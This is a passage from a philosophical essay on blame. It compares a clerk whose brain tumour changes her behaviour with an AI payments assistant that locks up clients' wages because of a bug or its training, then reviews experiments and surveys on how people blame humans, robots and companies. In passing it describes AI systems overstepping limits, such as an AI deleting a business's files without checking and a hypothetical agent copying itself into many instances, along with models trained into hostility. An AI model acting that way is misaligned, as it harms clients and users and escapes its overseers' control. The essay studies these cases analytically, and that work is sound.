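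But under Mele's condition, an agent who changes suddenly escapes blame only if she was responsible for her earlier values. The clerk plausibly was, because she must have had many chances to cut corners in twenty years, and she kept to her standards. GPT-4o's earlier good behaviour came entirely from OpenAI's training, just as its later hostility came entirely from the researchers' training, so it has a weaker case for escaping blame than the clerk. An assistant that had worked for years and shaped its own values through experience would have a stronger case.

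*From Neuroscience to Law* (2020) distinguishes natural rewiring of the brain from external interference with it. A woman who learns French rewires her brain, but nobody would call the lessons interference. This distinction is hard to apply to models, because they ordinarily acquire all their dispositions through training. The same procedure adjusts the same weights whether the examples teach honesty or fraud. One could count a stranger's fine-tuning as interference and the maker's as education, but that classification seems to depend on who owns the model and not on what happened to it.

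On a quality-of-will theory, the act shows less about a person whose character used to be different, as it would about Travis if neuroscientists had changed him the night before. On a reasons-responsiveness theory, the clerk's past matters only as evidence that something has damaged her abilities.

### Dysfunction and working as specified

To say that the tumour made something go wrong in the clerk, we need a standard of what should have happened. Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of psychiatry, proposed that a mental disorder is a harmful dysfunction, meaning that some mechanism in the person fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and society regards the result as harmful. On this view, grief is painful but is not a disorder if no mechanism has failed.

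The clerk with the tumour meets this definition if the tumour stops part of her frontal lobe from restraining her impulses. The clerk with the brutal upbringing may not meet it, because children may have evolved to become callous and greedy when they grow up among cruel adults. If so, his callousness comes from a mechanism that is working as it evolved to work.

Philosophers have been notably sceptical of Wakefield's proposal, according to *Defining Mental Disorder*, a collection of their responses to it. In *Essentialism Revisited*, Lilienfeld and Marino (1999) argued that people's judgements about disorder fit a looser concept built around typical examples. In a review of the collection, Fagerberg (2023) notes that Andreas De Block and Jonathan Sholl find the line between harm and dysfunction less neat than Wakefield claims, and that Rachel Cooper challenges his view that harm is whatever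 society disvalues.

Cooper's criticism matters for blame. In a society that admired ruthless selling, the clerk's new priorities might earn her a promotion. By Wakefield's definition she would then have no disorder, even though she would find it just as hard to stop. How much she is blamed for the transfer shouldn't depend on whether her society admires ruthless selling.

Natural selection did not shape the payments assistant, so the obvious standard for a bug is what the assistant's makers specified. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, argue that software still can't break down in the way a screwdriver can. If a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but writes one that adds them, every copy will add perfectly unless the hardware fails. They conclude that the error is in the design and that only the designer is responsible for it.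 In 2008, every copy of an update to the online game EVE Online included a file with the same name as one that the operating system needed to start up, and several thousand computers would not start.

de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument credits engineers with complete control over what a machine does. Software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably, and many people and processes are involved in running it. It can therefore perform badly without either a hardware failure or a design error. That sounds right for a payments assistant that runs on one company's model, follows another company's instructions and depends on a bank's computers. But this is a dispute about the makers' responsibility, not about whether the assistant has an excuse.

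With a trained system it can also be unclear what the specification is. The developers who rewarded the transfers got the assistant they specified. Those who rewarded income did too if the specification is the reward they wrote, but not if it is what they had in mind. Floridi and colleagues use the word "misfunction" for something that does its job but has a bad side effect that a comparable product would avoid, such as an oven that damages the kitchen floor. The assistant rewarded for income misfunctions in roughly this sense if other assistants can raise a firm's income without locking up anybody's wages.

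On a quality-of-will theory, an agent can work perfectly and still be to blame. Altehenger and colleagues imagine a combat drone whose only desire in combat is to kill people, whether or not they are legitimate targets. The drone would show ill will even if it were doing exactly what its makers built it to do.

On a reasons-responsiveness theory, dysfunction matters indirectly. Jefferson (2017), in *Brain dysfunction and moral culpability*, treats brain dysfunction as relevant only when it is evidence that someone lacks a psychological capacity, much as the reply to Morse does. The philosopher Marga Reimer points out that we tend to think psychopaths are not fully to blame if we see their brains as disordered, but may blame them fully if we see their brains as merely different. If Jefferson is right, the choice between "disordered" and "different" should not affect blame, because the psychopath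 has the same abilities either way. A bug report is weaker evidence of a missing capacity than a brain scan, because doctors know roughly what healthy frontal lobes do for people, whereas an AI system can fully meet its specification and still lack an ability that nobody thought to specify.

### Someone's intention

Nobody plans a tumour, although a doctor who prescribes dopamine drugs without warning the patient about gambling may be partly to blame for the debts. Training always has people behind it. Suppose three developers produce identical payments assistants:

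- Anna wants clients' money locked up, and rewards the model for doing it.
- Ben sees in testing that the model ignores payroll dates, but releases it anyway because the sales team has promised it for Monday.
- Carla tests her model carefully for a month and misses the problem.

The developers deserve very different amounts of blame, but their assistants are equally indifferent to clients and equally able to respond to reasons. Quality-of-will and reasons-responsiveness theories therefore imply that all three assistants deserve the same amount of blame. So does Mele's condition about values that an agent cannot shed. Anyone who judges Anna's assistant differently would have to hold that another agent's plan reduces blame in itself.

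In practice, though, Anna might not produce the same assistant as Carla. If she wanted the transfers to go through whatever the client said, she would test every plea a bookkeeper might make and retrain the model until none of them worked. Carla would have no reason to do that. Anna's assistant would probably respond to fewer reasons, so on a reasons-responsiveness theory it might be less to blame. Eddy Nahmias made a similar point about manipulators.

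### Part and whole

Surgeons could remove the schoolteacher's tumour without changing the rest of him. Engineers can similarly correct a faulty line of code if the assistant runs that line each time it scores a payment, but they cannot simply remove a preference that came from training.

A cause can be part of an agent even if someone could remove it. If a pill could cure ordinary greed, people who had not yet taken it would still be greedy. A better test than removability is whether the agent's own concerns made a difference to what it did. This is close to List's test for causal control, and *From Neuroscience to Law* treats it as a minimum for finding someone culpable.

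This helps with the assistant whose score for each payment leaves out the client's needs because of a bug. If the assistant has no concern for anyone beyond what is in that score, the bug has made it indifferent to its clients. But it might show concern in its other work. For example, it might remind the care home's manager on Wednesday about Friday's payroll, then make a transfer on Thursday that locks up the money. In that case, the bug kept its concern from affecting the payment, and more concern would have changed nothing, so the transfer would not show indifference.

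A trained-in preference gives an assistant no such defence, because it is one of the priorities the assistant acts on. A tumour might change the clerk's priorities so that she stops caring about the staff, or it might leave her caring about them but unable to restrain herself.

### Weak control and bad values

Tumours like the schoolteacher's seem to weaken restraint, whereas rewarding a system for income changes what it pursues and probably leaves it at least as good at pursuing goals as before. This may be the most important difference between the two causes, at least on a reasons-responsiveness theory.

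Hirstein (2021), in *Neuroscience and Normativity*, connects responsibility to the brain's cognitive control network, which handles planning, switching between tasks, monitoring and inhibition. A clerk with damage to this network might move the money on impulse and leave the confirmation on her desk. The trained assistant compares several investments, picks the one with the best commission and fills in the form correctly. Nothing seems wrong with its planning, so it cannot plead, as she can, that it was out of control.

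However, Fischer and Ravizza also require an agent to respond to some moral reasons. An assistant that gave clients' needs no weight at all might plan very well, but it could never treat a payroll date as a reason to stop. So the more completely training removes an assistant's concern for clients, the more blameworthy it looks on a quality-of-will theory, and the stronger its excuse on a reasons-responsiveness theory. JoJo, the dictator's son, is in a similar position if he can't see that torture is wrong.

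The payments assistant gives clients' needs some weight, but very little. If it would have left the wages alone had the commission been only fifty pence, it responds to the right reason, but much too weakly. Ordinary greedy people also respond too weakly to other people's needs, and we blame them for it.

It can be hard to tell whether someone lacks control or has stopped caring. Darby, Edersheim and Price, in *What Patients With Behavioral-Variant Frontotemporal Dementia Can Teach Us About Moral Responsibility*, discuss people whose disease makes them behave immorally although they can say that their behaviour is wrong. Perhaps they can't stop themselves, or perhaps they can say it is wrong but no longer feel that it matters. The same doubt arises about an AI assistant that explains why the staff need their wages and then locks up the money.

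### Noticing the problem and acting on it

A clerk who develops a strange urge can compare herself with how she was last year, and her husband may point out the change. If she does nothing until she can no longer resist the urge, she is to blame in the same way as a drunk driver, who may be unable to steer properly by the time he hits someone but could have chosen not to drive.

The payments assistant has less information about itself. If it has no record of how earlier versions behaved, it can't notice that it has changed, and experiments have found that some models describe their own tendencies very inaccurately. It also can't arrange its own retraining. The most it can usually do is leave itself a note to check payroll dates, if it has somewhere to keep one.

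Suppose the firm lets the system refer doubtful payments to a human. If the system records that the care home may need the money on Friday and goes ahead without referring the payment, it has missed another chance to respond to a reason. A quality-of-will theorist could also count this as further evidence of indifference. But if the firm gave the system no way to raise a doubt, its failure to raise one is not evidence of indifference.

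Memory also matters for Fischer and Ravizza's historical condition. If the firm wipes the assistant's memory every night and never uses complaints to train it, the assistant can't learn from its clients that they may fairly resent what it does.

### Copies and versions

After an operation on her tumour, the clerk is still the woman who moved the money. She remembers doing it, and the staff can ask her to apologise. Once developers have retrained an AI system, it is less clear whom the staff could ask for an apology.

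*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) describes a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. Its provider retrains it overnight on new hospital data for about a month. It is hard to say when, if ever, this retraining produces a new system. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats retraining as redesign, but that leaves open whether the result is a new system, since a kitchen can remain the same kitchen after a redesign.

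It is also unclear how to count AI systems that copy themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network. We could count them by model, by instance or by shared goal. Behaviour does not reliably show which instances share a goal, since two may act alike while pursuing different ones.

How many copies are to blame may depend on the kind of blame. Suppose thirty firms run identical copies of the payments assistant, but only one has a client with wages due on Friday. All thirty copies have the same preference for commission, so if one is callous, they all are. But only one locked up the care home's money, so at most one could be accountable for it. Similarly, if two brothers are equally dishonest but only one gets the chance to steal and takes it, we can think badly of both, but only the one who stole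 owes an apology for the theft.

Suppose the developers retrain the assistant that made the transfer until its preference for commission is gone. If it still has its records of the transfer and can explain what was wrong with it, it makes some sense to ask it to answer for the transfer, roughly as it does with the clerk after her operation. If the records are gone too, very little connects the new version to the transfer. The old version would still have been indifferent to the staff, just as a cruel person who has died was still cruel.

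Jefferson also considers the view that a patient's prognosis affects responsibility in diseases that progressively destroy the brain. Prognosis matters to how we should treat someone. But a man whose dementia will get worse and a man who will have his tumour removed next week may have had the same control when they acted, and if so, they seem equally to blame for what they did. For the same reason, a plan to retrain the assistant next month does not excuse what it does today.

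### The six versions under three theories

The AI systems in the table are assumed to have desires and to be otherwise open to blame. The last column is based on Mele's conditions on lost values and on values that an agent cannot shed, along with Fischer and Ravizza's condition on taking responsibility.

| Version | Quality of will | Reasons-responsiveness | Historical conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
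| Clerk with a tumour | Indifferent that day, but the act shows little about her lasting character | Less to blame if the tumour weakened her control or understanding | Not to blame if she could no longer bring herself to do otherwise |
| Clerk with a brutal upbringing | To blame | To blame, but less so if his childhood weakened his control or understanding | Probably to blame, since he can rethink his values and knows that people resent such acts |
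| Designed clerk | To blame | To blame | To blame, unless his designers made his greed impossible to shed |
| AI with a bug | To blame only if the score is all the concern it has | Not to blame if no client's need could have stopped it | Not to blame, unless it can correct for the error and has learned that others may resent what it does |
| AI trained to do it | To blame | To blame if a greater need or a smaller commission would have stopped it | Not to blame, unless it can drop the preference and has learned that others may resent what it does |
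| AI trained into it by accident | To blame | As for the AI trained to do it | As for the AI trained to do it |

The most surprising result may be that the last two rows agree. None of these theories makes an agent's blame depend on what its makers wanted, although whether the developers wanted the transfers does affect how much blame the developers deserve.

The clerk with the brutal upbringing gets no automatic leniency, which many people will find harsh. The law may be just as harsh, since Brookings (2016) describes a killer, Collera, who was severely abused and has a pattern of brain activity associated with poor self-control, yet appears to have no specific legal defence to murder. On a reasons-responsiveness theory, the clerk's childhood reduces his blame to the extent that it made restraint harder. Much of the remaining wish to go easy on him may be sympathy, like the sympathy readers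 feel for Robert Harris as a boy.

The AI with a bug has a stronger excuse than the other two AI systems, though not because it is faulty. The error may have kept its concern for clients from affecting the decision, or removed its reason to stop so completely that nothing about the client could have made a difference. If the error had only halved the weight it gave the client's needs, the assistant would have been much more like the trained ones.

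Calling the clerk with the tumour indifferent is not necessarily unfair to her, because a friend could consistently say that she acted callously but is not a callous person.

One could object that the human and AI cases in the table differ only in degree. Most of the verdicts depend on how much control or concern an agent had, or on how long its past was. Late fine-tuning resembles a tumour, early fine-tuning resembles a childhood, and there is no sharp line between them. If so, whatever we conclude about the clerk with the tumour should also apply to AI systems, with some adjustment for the differences in degree.

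The best reply is that a tumour happens to someone who already exists, whereas a model's original training produces whatever agent there is. The clerk can complain that the growth took away her restraint and the values she had lived by, but a newly trained model had no earlier restraint or values to lose. Although fine-tuning creates borderline cases, a tumour and original training are still different kinds of thing.

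This reply is convincing if we excuse the clerk because of what she lost, as under Mele's condition, but much weaker if we excuse her because she couldn't stop herself that Thursday. A man with brain damage from birth never had any restraint to lose either. If training left an assistant as unable to stop itself as he is, it would have the same excuse.

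## Surveys and experiments on how people assign blame

Several steps in the argument from defects appeal to what most people would say. A man with a tumour seems less to blame than a man with the same urges and no tumour, and Plum seems blameless when the neuroscientists press the button. Psychologists and philosophers have tested claims like these with vignettes, short stories whose versions differ in one detail. Each participant usually reads one version and rates how much blame the agent deserves. If researchers assign the versions at random and the ratings differ between them, the detail probably caused the difference.

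### Brain explanations of wrongdoing

Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012), in *The double-edged sword*, gave 181 American state trial judges a hypothetical case that resembled a real one. Every judge read that the convict was a psychopath. According to Stanford Law School's *How genetic explanations for violent behavior influence criminal sentencing* (2012), half the case files also contained scientific evidence that his psychopathy had a genetic cause. Judges who read this evidence gave him 12.83 years in prison on average, compared with 13.93 years from the others (Time, *My Brain Made Me Do It*), a reduction of about 8%. They still held him morally and legally responsible, so they treated the biological cause as mitigation and not as a full excuse.

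The researchers called such evidence a double-edged sword because it can make an offender seem less to blame but more likely to offend again. Allen, Vold and colleagues (2019) describe the same tension in *Reconciling the opposing effects of neurobiological evidence on criminal sentencing judgments*. In the judges' experiment, though, the fear of reoffending seems to have come from the diagnosis rather than the biological evidence. Science News' *Psychopaths get time off for bad brains* reports that the judges tended to see psychopaths as dangerous whether or not they had read that evidence. Both groups also gave sentences well above nine years, the average in real courts for non-psychopaths guilty of the same crime, aggravated battery. That comparison is loose because the real crimes may have been less serious than the invented one.

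Evidence that a crime had a cause in the brain is most likely to increase fear of reoffending when people expect the cause to last. If surgeons have removed a tumour that contributed to the crime, a judge has little reason to keep the offender locked up, but a judge who hears about a gene may conclude that the offender will never change. Sentence length is therefore a poor measure of blame, because a judge who comes to see an offender as less blameworthy but more dangerous might not change the sentence. To separate blame from perceived danger, researchers have to ask about each in its own question or let participants choose between prison and compulsory treatment.

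It is also unclear why the biological explanation helped the convict. The judges may have thought that a biological cause counts in a man's favour by itself, or that this man had less control than other psychopaths. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre criticised the first idea. Addiction and antisocial personality disorder also have biological bases, and half of all prisoners have a diagnosis of that disorder, so the same reasoning would shorten many sentences. This is close to Morse's objection that a cause is not an excuse. The objection does not apply to the second idea, but neither idea explains why the evidence influenced judges more when the defence presented it than when the prosecution did, since the convict's brain was the same in both cases.

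In *Explaining Away Responsibility* (Monterosso, Royzman and Schwartz, 2005), college students and suburban residents read about people who had behaved badly, some because of a physiological cause such as a chemical imbalance and others because of an experience such as having abusive parents. Participants excused people more when the cause was physiological. In those cases they were also more likely to call the behaviour "automatic" and less likely to mention willpower or character.

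Besides the type of cause, the vignettes in *Explaining away responsibility* varied how uniformly people with that cause behave badly and whether the threat of punishment would deter them. Both had smaller effects than the type of cause. Deterrence made a significant difference only when the cause was physiological.

This is some evidence against the narrower version of premise 4, on which a cause reduces blame only by damaging the agent's control. If participants had reasoned that way, they would have cared a great deal about whether a threat would have stopped the behaviour, just as it matters whether the clerk with the tumour stops when an auditor sits at the next desk. But they cared more about whether the cause was chemical or an unhappy childhood. Perhaps they assumed that people with abusive parents can still control themselves, and considered control only when the cause was physical.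 If so, many people would blame the clerk with the tumour less than the clerk with the brutal upbringing, even if both found it equally hard to stop.

Felipe De Brigard, Eric Mandelbaum and David Ripley got a different result in 2009. They described the cause of a man's wrongdoing to some participants in neurological terms and to others in psychological terms. Participants given the neurological description did not excuse him more than those given the psychological one. The two results may be compatible. A psychological disorder, like a brain disorder, is something wrong with a person now, whereas abusive parents are part of his past. People may excuse someone because they think he is ill, whether the illness is described as neurological or psychological.

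Believing that all choices are physical processes may also make people more lenient. The psychologist Joshua Greene told New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) that neuroscience could demonstrate this compellingly, and that new research suggested it affects people's moral and legal judgements. Such leniency would help the ordinary greedy clerk as much as the clerk with the tumour.

### Manipulators and the deeper self

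Philosophers disagree about why Plum seems blameless, and experiments have tested two of their explanations. One is that manipulation cuts a person off from his deeper self, meaning his most fundamental values. The other is that somebody else intended the result.

Chandra Sripada's 2012 experiment supports the first explanation. He compared judgements about a killer who had been manipulated with judgements about one who had not. He also asked participants whether the man had acted on corrupted information and whether the killing conflicted with his deeper self. Their answers statistically accounted for the effect of manipulation on how free they thought he was. Sripada concluded that people respond to the damage manipulation does to a person's mind, as many compatibilists had said, and not to the person's lack of ultimate control over what he is like.

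This kind of analysis cannot show which judgement came first. Someone might say that the murder wasn't really him because they had already decided to excuse the killer. People's ideas about the deeper self may also depend on whether they approve of what someone did. Cullen, in *When do circumstances excuse?*, found that moral attitudes often predict people's preferred explanation of an act far better than their beliefs about what the act depended on do. People tend to assume that others are good deep down, so they look for outside causes when someone behaves badly. In one of Cullen's studies, luck in how an action came about reduced blame more readily than praise.

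Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw tested the second explanation in 2015, using cases in which someone does wrong under pressure created by a third party. Suppose, as an invented example, that a landlord turns off the heating in January and his freezing tenant burns a neighbour's fence to keep warm. The landlord may have turned it off to save money, or because he hated the neighbour and wanted the tenant to burn the fence. The tenant is equally cold either way. In such cases, participants blamed the wrongdoer less when the third party had intended the wrongdoing.

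The effect appeared only when the act was exactly what the third party had intended. If the landlord wanted the tenant to burn the neighbour's shed, but the tenant burned the fence instead, the landlord's plan should not have reduced the tenant's blame. Phillips and Shaw traced the effect to participants' impression that the third party was controlling the agent. They ruled out two simpler explanations: that participants were moving blame from one person to the other, and that they thought the intended pressure was harder to resist.

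Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo (2017) ran seven experiments to test which features of manipulation affect blame. Blame fell most when the manipulator bypassed the agent's mental states, so that the outcome no longer depended on what the agent thought or wanted. They explain that if the victim would have died whatever the agent thought, the agent's thoughts seem to matter less to the death.

These results suggest that both explanations are partly right and that bypassing has the larger effect. Another person's intention may matter mostly because it makes people think the agent's own choices could not have changed the result, as Nahmias suggested about Plum. This would also explain why Cova found so little support for the zygote argument, because Diana intended what Ernie did but nothing bypassed his mind when he did it.

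People give weight to a third party's intention when they assign blame, whereas the theories in the table of six versions ignore what an assistant's developers wanted. If ordinary people judge machines as Phillips and Shaw's participants judged people, many will blame Anna's assistant, which she trained to lock up clients' money, less than Carla's, which learned to do so by accident. This may be a mistake, since the assistants are identical.

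### Robots, companies and cars

People can excuse an AI only if they are willing to blame it in the first place. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested this willingness with a story about Jarvis, who manages a company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that could make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in whether many people fell ill after a dry season or nobody did because heavy rain diluted the fertiliser.

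The analysis included 513 Americans, each of whom read one of the twelve versions. They judged Jarvis's action about equally wrong whatever type of agent Jarvis was. Jarvis's knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame, accounting for about 22% of the variation that the other factors did not explain, compared with under 4% for the type of agent. Participants blamed the robot somewhat less than the human, and the company about as much as the human.

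Stuart and Kneer tested whether participants were only speaking loosely when they said that the robot "knew", as people do when they say that a car "wants" to change lanes. They offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants were no more likely to prefer these for the robot than for the human or the company. This suggests that they meant "knew" literally, although it doesn't show what they thought knowledge in a robot would be.

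Surprisingly, the robot received less blame when people fell ill than when rain prevented the illness. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once harm has occurred, people want to hold a human responsible, and so they play down what the robot knew. The evidence for this effect is thin, because the difference was only just significant when the robot knew about the pollution and did not reach significance when it did not know.

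Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Edmond Awad and colleagues found in 2020 that when a human driver and an automated car shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the car less than the driver. In other studies, people have blamed automated drivers more than human ones for the same accident. The results depend on details such as who else could have prevented the harm, so a single experiment is unlikely to show how people judge AI in general.

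In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people, a sample representative of the United States by age, sex and ethnicity, about 14 AI systems and 12 other things, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant saw pictures and two-sentence descriptions of 13 of these and rated each one's ability to plan and control itself, ability to feel pain and pleasure, and moral agency, meaning its capacity to do right or wrong.

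On a scale from 0 to 100, the average moral agency score was 94 for an adult human, 55 for a Tesla with Full Self-Driving and 23 for a Roomba vacuum. The Tesla scored about the same as a chimpanzee, and ChatGPT about the same as a cat. How much of a mind people saw in each system does not fully explain these scores. Participants gave Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, the highest rating for planning and self-control, but rated its moral agency fairly low. The Tesla may have scored higher than Cicero because a car can kill someone, unlike a program that lies in a board game.

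The scores are a rough guide to blame at best. Each was the average of two answers, about how wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person and how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. Someone could give a high score on the first question because running people over is terrible, without thinking that a car deserves to be held responsible. Even a dinner plate scored 9. Most of the systems in the survey also do much less on their own than an agent that handles a firm's payments, and people may judge such agents differently.

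### Where an AI's share of the blame goes

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four cases in which generative AI contributed to an accidental harm. In one case, an editor gave an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system and the text leaked. In another, an AI system deleted a business's files after the man in charge of the server had ignored two emails advising him to make backups. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself, and they assigned some of the fault to the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

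About 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case. They did so in 40% of answers about the manuscript case and 37% about the deletion case, but in only 16% about the faked kidnapping and 10% about the harmful weight-loss plan. The researchers had written the first two cases so that the company deploying the AI helped to cause the harm, and the other two so that it did not. People who thought that everyday AI systems can plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame the AI, which again suggests that blame for machines does not depend much on how human they seem.

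If a company is responsible for what its AI does, the AI's share of the fault should pass to the company. Three participants who gave identical first answers about the manuscript show how differently people dealt with it:

| | Author (victim) | Company | Editor (user) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First participant, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
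| Second participant, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third participant, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first participant gave the AI's whole share to the company. The second divided it among the other three in proportion to their existing shares. The third more than doubled the author's share and reduced the company's, although nothing in the story had changed.

In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company after the AI was removed from the list. Much of this shift came from participants scaling up the remaining shares, as the second participant had. When the researchers allowed for that, the figure fell to 27%. No group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some of the remaining shift may be ordinary inconsistency rather than a response to the AI's removal. Participants were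 also allocating legal fault, which only partly overlaps with moral blame.

The results are relevant to Véliz's fear that blaming algorithms would let the people behind them escape blame. Some participants who had assigned fault to the AI did not shift it to the company even after the AI was excluded. But one participant gave the AI's share to its maker, reasoning that someone must bear the burden if a machine can't.

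The participants' comments also show two ways of thinking about an AI's part in a harm. One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the files because it had acted without checking with anyone, and gave its company no separate blame. Another gave the AI in the manuscript case only 20%, because it was up to the company to teach it not to repeat confidential text. This second participant in effect applied premise 4 to a machine, treating the AI as at fault, but less so because someone else was responsible for what it had learned.

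### Faults, effort and training

A direct test of the argument from defects would keep an AI's harmful act the same and vary whether it came from a bug, deliberate programming or training. An experiment by Sophie van der Woerdt and Pim Haselager comes close. Stuart and Kneer report that participants blamed robots more when they seemed to fail from lack of effort than from lack of ability. Participants also saw more signs of agency in the robots that seemed not to be trying.

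The payments assistant with the bug resembles the robot that lacks an ability, if the bug stops it from taking any client's needs into account. The assistant that has learned to prefer commission is more like the robot that isn't trying, because it could have protected the wages but gave them little weight. If people judge the assistants as they judge the robots, they should blame the one with the bug less, which would fit the reasons-responsiveness theory. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because seeming not to try is not the same as having a trained-in disposition.

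People may also respond differently to explanations of how machines and humans work. Physiological explanations of human behaviour made it seem automatic and reduced blame. But when Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti told participants about the algorithm of an AI that had caused harm, they saw more of a mind in it and blamed it more. This is possibly because people assume that a person makes choices, so a chemical imbalance suggests that something has interfered, whereas they may think of a machine as a mere tool until they learn how it weighs options. If this is right, a technical account of the payments assistant's training could make people harsher towards it, while a brain scan might make them more lenient towards the clerk.

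A good experiment on the payments case would tell one group that the transfer resulted from a bug, another that it resulted from deliberate training, and a third that it resulted from accidental training, while keeping the transfer and the harm to the care home the same. It would ask how much blame the assistant and its developers each deserve, because otherwise anger at Anna could look like leniency towards her assistant. It would also ask whether the assistant could have left the wages alone. Participants might blame the assistant with the bug less only because they thought it couldn't have done otherwise, and their answers would then reflect its lack of control rather than the bug itself.

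### What practitioners say

People who build and study AI systems tend to be more sceptical about blaming them. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, who had an average of 6 years of experience. Thirteen had technical roles, 7 had legal roles and 7 worked on AI's place in society. A professor of computer science compared blaming an AI to being bitten by a dog and suing the dog instead of its owner. An engineering manager could not imagine how an AI would be sanctioned, since nobody can put an algorithm in jail.

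An AI engineer explained why a harmful tendency that comes from training is harder to blame on anyone than a bug is. In ordinary software, the engineer said, it is clear that "line 300 in a specific file caused the problem", whereas AI systems are probabilistic and it is difficult to point at one person. A researcher asked whether a developer who set a model's starting parameters is still accountable after the model has spent six months learning from new data. Neither remark shows that the AI is to blame. If nobody can find out who caused a harm, it may be impossible to blame the right person, but that does not shift the blame to someone else.

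Another participant said that punishing a machine is probably inadequate if you cannot rehabilitate it. Rehabilitating a person usually requires them to accept that they did wrong, but retraining can often change a model's behaviour without requiring this.

The interviews show which reasons experienced people find natural, but not how common those reasons are. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and originally conducted the interviews for a wider project on accountability. Professionals who build AI also have an interest in where the blame goes, but those who denied that an AI can be blamed were arguing against that interest, since developers would benefit if people blamed the software.

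### Intuitions as evidence

Surveys can undermine an argument that relies on a premise being obvious. If most people blamed Plum in the case where neuroscientists manipulate him by pressing a button, for example, Pereboom would need other support for his first premise, that Plum is not responsible.

Experiments can also test why people find a premise obvious. If people excuse manipulated agents because they assume the manipulation damaged the agents' minds, as Sripada's results suggest, Pereboom cannot extend their verdict to ordinary people without such damage. He can reply that Plum, the manipulated agent in his example, has no such damage either. But then the reactions of participants who assumed damage do not support his premise, because they were judging a different case.

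Small changes in a question can reverse the answer. In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a deterministic universe to two groups. They asked one group whether anyone in it could be fully morally responsible, and 86% said no. The other group read about a man in the same universe who burns his wife and children to death so that he can be with his secretary, and 72% said that he was fully morally responsible. The results don't show whether the horror of the crime distorted the second group's judgement or the first group could not judge properly without a particular person in mind. Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray later found that many people who think determinism rules out responsibility mistakenly take it to mean that a person's own beliefs and desires make no difference to what he does.

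Some influences on people's judgements have nothing to do with what the agent deserves. For example, Jarvis had no control over whether it rained on the potato fields. In the last part of the mock-juror study, participants learned how the percentages of fault they assigned would determine payments. One participant, under a rule that gives a victim nothing if half the fault is his, lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another, under a rule that could make a company pay all the damages if it had most of the fault, raised the company's share from 10% to 51%. This participant assumed that the company had told the editor the manuscript would be safe, which the story did not say. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed one of these thresholds, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group, but these cases show that the reasons people give for a verdict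 are not always what led them to it.

Some such judgements may still have value. In 84% of the same study's comparisons between parties, the mock jurors gave at least as much fault to a party they thought had both a duty and the ability to prevent the harm as to one they thought lacked one or both. Shuffling the shares of fault at random would have produced this pattern in 58% of comparisons. This is some evidence that people connect fault with what someone could have done, as the narrower version of premise 4 does.

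A judgement could be wrong even if everyone shared it. In 1386 a court in Normandy had a pig executed for killing a child. If a survey had found that the whole town thought the pig deserved it, we would have learned what the townspeople believed without learning anything about the pig. Someone who thinks that Tesber is blameworthy has to show that it has a will of the right kind, and a high blame rating from 975 Americans would not show that.

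Surveys matter more on Watson's reading of Strawson, which makes responsibility depend on people's actual practice of blaming. But people don't yet seem to have a settled practice of blaming machines. When Nguyen, Xu and colleagues invited mock jurors to blame an AI, about a third did so at least once. Those jurors disagreed about whether the AI had acted on its own or only as its company had taught it.

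## Where the blame goes after real incidents

When researchers told mock jurors that an AI cannot bear fault, some moved its share of the blame to the company, and others to the user or even the victim. Some philosophers think that in certain cases nobody should get that share. Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004, meaning that nobody has enough control over a machine to take responsibility for what it does.

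### The responsibility gap

*Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) sets out the reasoning. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. A machine that learns from data and acts on its own may do things that its makers and users could neither control nor foresee, so they are not responsible for those things. The machine isn't responsible either, because it lacks abilities that responsibility requires. Sparrow (2007) compared blaming programmers for what an autonomous weapon does to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

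The argument holds only if the harm was unforeseeable, and harm can be foreseeable even when a machine acts autonomously. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground can't know which child it will bite, but can foresee that it may well bite somebody.

#### The person who pressed the button

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that whoever switches a system on keeps enough control to be responsible. He imagines a car factory that runs without people, except that someone must press a button to begin each production cycle. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it instead of stopping. Nobody ordered the redesign, but Calderonio denies that the robots decided on it, because they could not choose a different goal or refuse to start, whereas a person can stay in bed when the alarm goes off. He also rejects Sparrow's comparison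 with parents, since children grow up and stop depending on them, while an AI system always needs somebody to activate it.

He then applies this to a commander who launches an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. The commander could have chosen not to launch it, and knew that such a weapon might make mistakes.

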